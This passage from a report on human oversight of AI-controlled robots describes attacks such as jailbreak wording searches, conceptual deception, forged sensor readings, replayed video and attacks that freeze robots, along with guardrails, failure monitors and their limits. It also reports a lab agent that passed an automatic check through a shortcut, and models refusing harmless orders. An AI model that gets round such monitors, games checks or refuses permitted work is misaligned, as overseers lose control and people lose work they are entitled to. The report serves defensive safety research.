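| All requests approved, out of 1,000 | 930 | 930 |

A company has to know which requests were harmful to tell the reviewers apart, and the most direct way is to stage some harmful requests, as in the test programs described earlier. The time people spend on each request is a weaker clue. Someone who approves a long request as quickly as a short one may not be reading either of them, but an experienced user may recognise a familiar command.

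There are still good reasons to expect people to approve requests out of habit. People tend to miss rare targets, such as one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones. Passi and Singh argue that people also grow complacent about reliable software agents, as they do about other reliable machines. They add that companies often find it easier to add an approval prompt than to build a usable account of what the agent has done. People may therefore click "approve" because the prompt gives them too little information to judge the request, and more diligence wouldn't solve that.

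Claude Code's users also differ from a robot's supervisor in that they have usually set the task themselves, so they know roughly what the tool should be doing, and they can often undo a bad change to a file. A warehouse supervisor approves orders that other people have given, and may be unable to undo the result. The 93% figure is therefore a reason for caution about approval prompts in general, but it can't be used to estimate how a robot's supervisor would behave.

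Asking supervisors to choose between options, instead of approving a single plan, might make habitual approval harder. A supervisor can answer "Drive down aisle four?" by pressing the same button all day, but has to at least read the options to choose between "wait for the cleaner to leave" and "drive while the cleaner is inside". KnowNo asks people to choose in this way, but Ren and colleagues didn't test whether it reduces careless answers.

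### From an approved description to a movement

A supervisor approves a description of what the robot will do, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on how it actually moves. The two can differ even without an attacker. In KnowNo's kitchen tests, 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of tasks, so about one correct plan in eight failed when the robot tried to carry it out.

BadRobot, a set of attacks published in 2024, exploited the fact that a model can refuse a request in words and still produce the harmful commands. Those robots' commands were at least readable, so a supervisor or a program could have checked them and ignored the refusal.

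Many vision-language-action models produce no such commands, so the supervisor can approve only the original instruction. If a hidden trigger changes the robot's movements, that instruction, such as "put the box on the shelf", stays the same.

A person can review the written subtasks of π0.5 and the editable paths of MolmoAct, but these describe only part of the movement. "Move the barrier aside" could mean a gentle push or a violent shove, and a path doesn't show how hard the robot will grip. An attack might also alter the movement without changing the written subtask.

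Passi and Singh saw a similar mismatch in a computational biology laboratory that was testing software agents. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across all the flies, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average, so the final numbers passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had done the work.

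Asking the model to explain itself afterwards isn't a reliable solution. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. With a robot, the explanation may also come too late to prevent harm.

A better approach is to make the approval a limit that separate software enforces. The supervisor might approve a drive "in aisle four, at no more than 0.6 metres per second, with the barrier closed", and an independent controller would stop the robot if it broke any of these conditions. The supervisor then doesn't have to trust the model's description of its own movements. However, limits on place and speed can't prevent every kind of harm, because a robot could stay within them and still tip the wrong chemical into the tank.

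## What safeguards does the human overseer need?

Overseers need automatic safeguards that act before they do. If fixed limits and monitors bring the robot to a safe halt, the overseer doesn't have to react faster than a moving machine and can take several minutes to decide whether to restart it. Overseers also need controls and information about the robot that an attacker can't alter, because even a careful decision will probably be wrong if it is based on forged information.

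### Who acts when

The layers of checks that Liu and colleagues propose, running at different speeds, leave out the person. One way to include them is to divide the work by how soon somebody or something has to act:

| Layer | Time it needs | Example in the warehouse | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on speed, force and area | About 0.1 seconds | At most 0.6 metres per second while the barrier is open | Whether the robot should be doing this job |
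| Automatic monitors | From a fraction of a second to a few seconds | Pause the robot if an order conflicts with the state of the aisle | Whether an unusual order is legitimate |
| Person | From several seconds to hours | Resume, change or cancel the job | Anything that can't wait |

A fixed speed limit works even when an attack goes unnoticed. At 0.6 metres per second the robot has 16% of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5, so a collision does less damage. As with the approved limits described earlier, a separate controller has to enforce the speed limit, using simple inputs such as the barrier switch.

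Monitors make more mistakes because they have to interpret what is happening. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report on software agents, describes monitors that either halt the agent or refer the problem to a person. It recommends stronger monitoring where the stakes are high and actions are hard to undo, and warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm its operators. A warehouse monitor can halt the robot before calling the supervisor, since a stopped robot seldom hurts anyone.

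### One suspected attack

Here is how the arrangement might deal with an attack on the warehouse robot. The times are invented for illustration.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot receives an order to drive down aisle four at full speed. The message claims that the site manager has approved it. |
| 0.1 s | The barrier switch reads "open", so the motor controller limits the robot to 0.6 metres per second. |
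| 1 s | A monitor finds that the order conflicts with the open barrier. It pauses the robot before the robot reaches the aisle. |
| 10 s | The supervisor opens the alert and sees the order, the account that sent it, a separate view of the aisle and the words "barrier open, one person behind it". |
| 2 min | The supervisor rings the manager on a known number. The manager knows nothing about the order. |
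| 4 min | The supervisor cancels the order and suspends the account that sent it. |
| 25 min | The cleaner has left and closed the barrier. A colleague checks the robot's remaining orders, and the supervisor lets it resume. |

The supervisor took ten seconds to open the alert, which would have been far too slow to stop a moving robot but did no harm here. If the monitor had missed the conflict, the robot would have entered the aisle at 0.6 metres per second, and the automatic check on its scanner could have stopped it within about 20 centimetres of detecting the cleaner. If the manager really had approved the drive, the pause would have delayed it by a few minutes.

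This arrangement gives an attacker a new target, the decision to resume. The attacker might send the supervisor a second message complaining about the delay, or just wait if the robot restarts by itself when nobody answers. The robot should therefore stay paused until a person decides.

That rule has a drawback, because some attackers only want the robot to stop. Liu and colleagues describe *FreezeVLA*, in which altered images make a robot's model stop acting, and *Semantic Denial of Service*, which abuses safety triggers to make a robot refuse or halt repeatedly. A run of unexplained pauses may itself be an attack, so the supervisor's screen should group them together rather than show each as a separate nuisance.

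### How RoboGuard checks a plan

RoboGuard is an automatic guardrail for robots whose plans come from a language model. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed it to take account of the robot's surroundings, which an ordinary chatbot filter ignores. It works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, its operators give RoboGuard general safety rules, such as not harming people or blocking emergency exits, and a description of what the robot can do.
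2. While the robot works, RoboGuard reads its world model, a map in the form of a graph that records places, objects and how they connect.
3. A separate language model works out what the general rules mean in this particular place and writes the answer as logical constraints. The designers call this model the "root of trust" and shield it from the user's messages, so that a malicious prompt can't reach it directly.
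4. A planning program compares the robot's proposed plan with the constraints. If they conflict, it produces a plan that obeys the constraints and keeps as much of the user's request as it can.

In the warehouse, the third step might produce this constraint:

G (barrier four open → not in aisle four)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be true". The plan to drive down the aisle would break the constraint, so RoboGuard might send the robot by another route. Unlike a filter that reads one order at a time, RoboGuard can catch the two harmless orders from earlier, because the first order has changed the map by the time the robot plans the second.

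In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), the project's web page, reports no loss of performance on safe plans. Ravichandran and his colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with the guardrail in mind. These succeeded in 2.5% to 5.2% of cases, so the 2.3% figure slightly understates the risk from a determined attacker. Their test on a real robot was small.

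Even a 5.2% success rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, 20 attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success. Attempts on the same robot are probably not independent, but the risk can still add up, so RoboGuard should alert someone after the third or fourth blocked plan, while there is still time to find out who is sending the orders.

RoboGuard also depends on an accurate world model. If an attacker falsifies the barrier's state, the constraint above is satisfied and the robot may drive. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that even a perfectly built plan checker can give a false sense of safety if someone has forged the facts it uses.

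### A less flattering outside test

RoboGuard did much less well when another team tested it. The *RoboJailBench* benchmark (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a defence blocks harmful orders and whether the robot still accepts harmless ones. Each test pairs an image with two orders that are possible in that scene. If the image shows a water bottle on a counter, for example, the harmful order is to smash it and the harmless one is to put it in a drawer.

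The security rate is 100% minus the average success rate of four attacks. The utility rate is the share of harmless orders that the model accepts. The benchmark combines them as a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × security × utility / (security + utility)

A model that refuses everything has perfect security and no utility, so its combined score is zero. An ordinary average would give it 50%.

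Yeke and colleagues used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 as the model under attack. They compared RoboGuard with a safety prompt from Google researchers, which is simply extra text in the model's instructions. These are the security rates:

| Source of the scenes | No defence | Safety prompt | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own images | 52.5% | 56.7% | 65.0% |
| DROID (robot manipulation) | 83.0% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
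| RH20T (manipulation with contact) | 39.8% | 51.5% | 45.8% |
| RoboVQA (long tasks) | 42.0% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| Robo2VLM (robot manipulation) | 81.0% | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| PhysicalAI AV (driving) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 63.5% |

The simple average of the six rows is about 59% without a defence, 66% with the safety prompt and 65% with RoboGuard. The difference between the two defences is within the margin of error.

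How much RoboGuard helped depended heavily on the attack. On the benchmark's own images, it cut the success rate of RoboPAIR, which searches automatically for effective wording, from 81% to 31%. It made no difference in any of the six sets against "conceptual deception", which describes a harmful act in innocent-sounding terms and still succeeded 94% of the time on the benchmark's own images. Conceptual deception closely resembles the meaning-displacement attacks for which Failure-First recommends human oversight, but these tests included no human overseer, so they don't show whether a person would stop it.

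The benchmark may underrate RoboGuard. It shows the model a single image and accepts only "okay" or "deny", whereas RoboGuard is meant to keep checking a map while the robot works. Yeke and colleagues had to supply the map and rules themselves. They also found that when RoboGuard turned an order into program calls, it sometimes dropped the words that made the order dangerous, such as "boiling" or "violently".

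Neither defence seemed to reduce usefulness much. With RoboGuard, the model accepted every harmless order in all six sets, compared with 89% to 98% without it. A guardrail that only blocks orders can't make a model accept more of them, so the RoboGuard setup probably changed how the model answered. This is a reason for some caution about the perfect score.

Refusals of harmless orders create work for the supervisor. In tests without attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 98.3% of harmful orders but accepted only 94.9% of harmless ones, while GPT 5.4 Nano rejected 96.2% and accepted 99.5%. If ordinary warehouse orders gave the same rates, a supervisor would have to handle about 51 needless refusals per 1,000 harmless orders with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 with GPT 5.4 Nano. Although GPT 5.4 Nano rejected slightly fewer harmful orders, it might be the safer choice if it leaves the supervisor enough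 time to check risky orders carefully.

### Detectors for robots without a readable plan

RoboGuard works by checking a plan, but many vision-language-action models don't produce one. Researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor a model's internal activity or proposed movements and raise an alarm when failure looks likely.

Most of these detectors limit only the number of false alarms. *SAFE* (2025) records the detector's scores during successful runs and uses them to set the alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful runs triggers an alarm. Suppose that share is 10%, a robot completes 100 jobs in an eight-hour shift, and the supervisor spends four minutes on each alarm. False alarms from one robot could then take up 40 minutes of the shift, and those from 12 robots could fill it. A higher threshold saves time but misses more failures, a trade-off that *SAFECAST*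 (2026) also describes.

Like KnowNo's guarantee, the limit on false alarms holds only when new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) both state this condition.

A newer detector, VLA-TuG, also has a target for the share of failures it catches in time. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained it on what the robot's model was doing before, but not after, each failure. They counted an alarm as early only if it came by the time the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have taken over.

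VLA-TuG can also withhold a threshold if it can't support the requested rates, so a company learns before the robot starts work that the monitor isn't good enough. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target. In the other runs, VLA-TuG met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% for older methods.

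It still misses many failures. On a real robot, its early-detection rate averaged about 48% for familiar tasks and 26% for a new one, across all settings with a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. A supervisor who relied on it during unfamiliar work would often learn of a failure too late or not at all.

The delay is much less of a problem. VLA-TuG takes about 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics processor to score a chunk of movements, and the score is ready before the robot carries out that chunk, so the monitor should be able to cancel it before it begins. In the simulated tests each chunk lasted 400 milliseconds, in which time a mobile robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second would cover 60 centimetres.

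The accuracy of another detector, FailureSpot, depends heavily on the robot's model. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested it in simulation on three models. At its most accurate setting, its alarms came before the average moment at which failures began. For the model π0, a randomly chosen failing moment in a new task received a higher danger score than a normal moment about 90% of the time. For OpenVLA, the figure was 63% to 67%, while guessing would give 50%. When Podolinsky and colleagues compared FailureSpot with VLA-TuG, FailureSpot detected fewer failures early in every setting they reported. These detectors, like RoboGuard, may therefore look better in their designers' tests.

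All these experiments concern ordinary failures such as missed grasps and stalled movements. An attack can make a robot perform the wrong task competently, and a detector trained on such failures might not flag it.

VLA-TuG reports that at least 58% to 71% of its alarms should be real, depending on the setting, but failures were common in its tests. Attacks would be much rarer, so hardly any alarms would signal one, as in the earlier alarm calculation. Many might still be useful because they would reveal ordinary faults.

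An overseer can check an alarm faster if it comes with a likely cause. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using its top three predictions to choose between stopping, retrying and handing over to a person. Retrying is a poor choice after a suspected attack because it gives the attacker another attempt.

### Protecting the person's picture and commands

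An attacker who can't get past the monitors may try to mislead the supervisor. Few researchers work on this. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 6 of the 58 attack records but only 2 of the 61 defences concern the software, networks and outside services that carry messages between a robot and everything else.

The survey recommends signed messages and a verifiable identity for each device. To sign a message, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message's contents. The receiver then checks the code, which fails if anyone has changed the message or if it came from a device without the key. Each message also needs a timestamp or serial number. Otherwise, an attacker could record an hour of video of an empty aisle and play it back while the cleaner is there. The supervisor's screen should show the age of the picture and go blank when the picture is too old, because a frozen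 view of a quiet aisle looks like a live one.

Signing protects messages only if the keys are handled securely. The Unitree G1 humanoid described earlier relied on fixed encryption keys, which helped a researcher decrypt its files. Liu and colleagues cite work on ROS 2, widely used robot software, which found that key storage and configuration could remain open to attack even with the security features switched on. A signature also does not show that a message is true, since a camera pointed at a misleading sign will send an authentic picture of it.

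The supervisor therefore also needs the independent view discussed earlier, such as a fixed aisle camera, with its own connection to the control desk. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a monitor record how independent it is of the robot's model and data. The same check is useful for the supervisor's screen, because the video, map and written summary amount to a single source if they all pass through one computer on the robot.

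The stop command has to bypass the AI model, for the reasons given in the discussion of emergency stops. Resuming needs more protection than stopping. Anyone near the robot should be able to stop it without a password, because a false stop usually just causes a delay. A false resume command can injure someone, so the robot should accept that command only from an identified person, through an authenticated link, and only for the job that person has reviewed. If the link fails, the robot should go to its safe state and wait there.

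A second person should review unusual orders that come with pressure. Suppose one supervisor wrongly approves 20% of such orders. If a colleague with the same error rate judges independently, both wrongly approve only 4%. If the colleague copies the first answer half the time, the figure rises to 12%. The colleague should therefore see the order before hearing the supervisor's opinion, and should confirm it through a different contact where possible.

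The argument for a second person rests more on this kind of reasoning than on experiments with robots, and pairs of people searching images have had mixed results, which is a reason not to expect too much. The rule should cover only a few kinds of order, such as moving a safeguard or resuming after a suspected attack. It should never apply to stopping a robot, because one person's worry is reason enough to stop it.

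### Measuring the whole arrangement

Testing a guardrail, a detector and a supervisor separately doesn't show how well they work together. The supervisor may relax because the detector is good, or stop reading its alerts because there are too many. A company can find out only by staging unannounced attacks during ordinary shifts, including at night and during handovers.

Liu and colleagues suggest starting in simulators, then testing whether attacks still work with real cameras and sensors, and only then using a complete robot. For risky tests on real machines, they recommend cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. In the warehouse, a dummy could take the cleaner's place.

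Each exercise should produce a few simple measurements:

- whether the robot stopped before it would have caused harm, and which layer stopped it
- the time from the first sign of the attack to a safe state, with the slowest cases reported as well as the typical one
- whether anyone let the robot resume while the danger was still there

The company should also count unnecessary stops during normal work, for example per 1,000 jobs. Liu and colleagues add two other measures, the share of ordinary tasks the robot completes and how often it recovers properly after an intervention.

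A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that the arrangement stops all 30 attacks in 30 independent exercises. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After 30 exercises without a miss, a company can say with 95% confidence only that its oversight arrangement misses no more than about 10% of such attacks. One miss in 30 would raise that limit to about 15%. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% would take 299 exercises without a miss, or eleven and a half years at one exercise a fortnight.

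Even the 10% limit applies only to the mix of attacks in the exercises. If the 30 exercises consisted of ten pressure attacks, ten compositional attacks and ten false sensor readings, the limit for each type would be about 26%. Repeating one scenario 30 times with the same supervisor wouldn't give 30 independent results, because the supervisor would learn to expect it.

The total can also hide how much the person contributes. Suppose that automatic safeguards stop 24 of the 30 attacks, the supervisor stops 4 of the remaining 6, and 2 succeed. Together they stop 93%, but the supervisor faced only six attacks, so the supervisor's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. A company that wants to know how well its supervisors stop attacks should run extra simulator exercises with the automatic safeguards switched off.

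### Do good safeguards make the person redundant?

The supervisor may seem to add only delay if software can limit the robot's speed, check its plans and predict its failures. People can also overturn correct automatic decisions. In Austin, the car correctly stopped for the school bus, then drove on after a person gave it the wrong answer. An attacker might find it easier to persuade a tired supervisor to press "resume" than to defeat all three software safeguards.

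The usual reply is that safety involves more than movement. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes three kinds: action safety (obeying physical limits), decision safety (choosing actions that suit the situation) and human-centred safety (doing what people intend and expect). Machines are clearly better than people at enforcing physical limits, but the other two kinds often depend on facts that no sensor records, such as whether the manager gave the order or whether the cleaner plans to come back for her bucket.

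That reply doesn't prove that a person must make these judgements. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue for layered automatic guardrails that take more of the context into account. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, a university account of their paper, illustrates the idea with a robot deciding whether it is safe to use a crossing. (Five of the paper's nine authors also designed RoboGuard, so it isn't independent support for that approach.) Better instruments could also do some of the supervisor's work. If cleaners carried badges that a reader at the barrier could detect, nobody would have to ring round to ask whether the aisle was empty.

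The case for human oversight is strongest when the robot is waiting to resume. The monitor has detected something abnormal but may be unable to determine whether the cause has gone. If it clears the robot using the same data that the attacker falsified, the robot may return to the dangerous job. A person can walk to the aisle, ring the manager or take the robot out of service for inspection.

As monitoring software improves, a company could reasonably employ fewer supervisors. They would still get the cases the software couldn't settle, and each of these would probably take longer, so a staffing plan based on 30-second answers would leave too little time.
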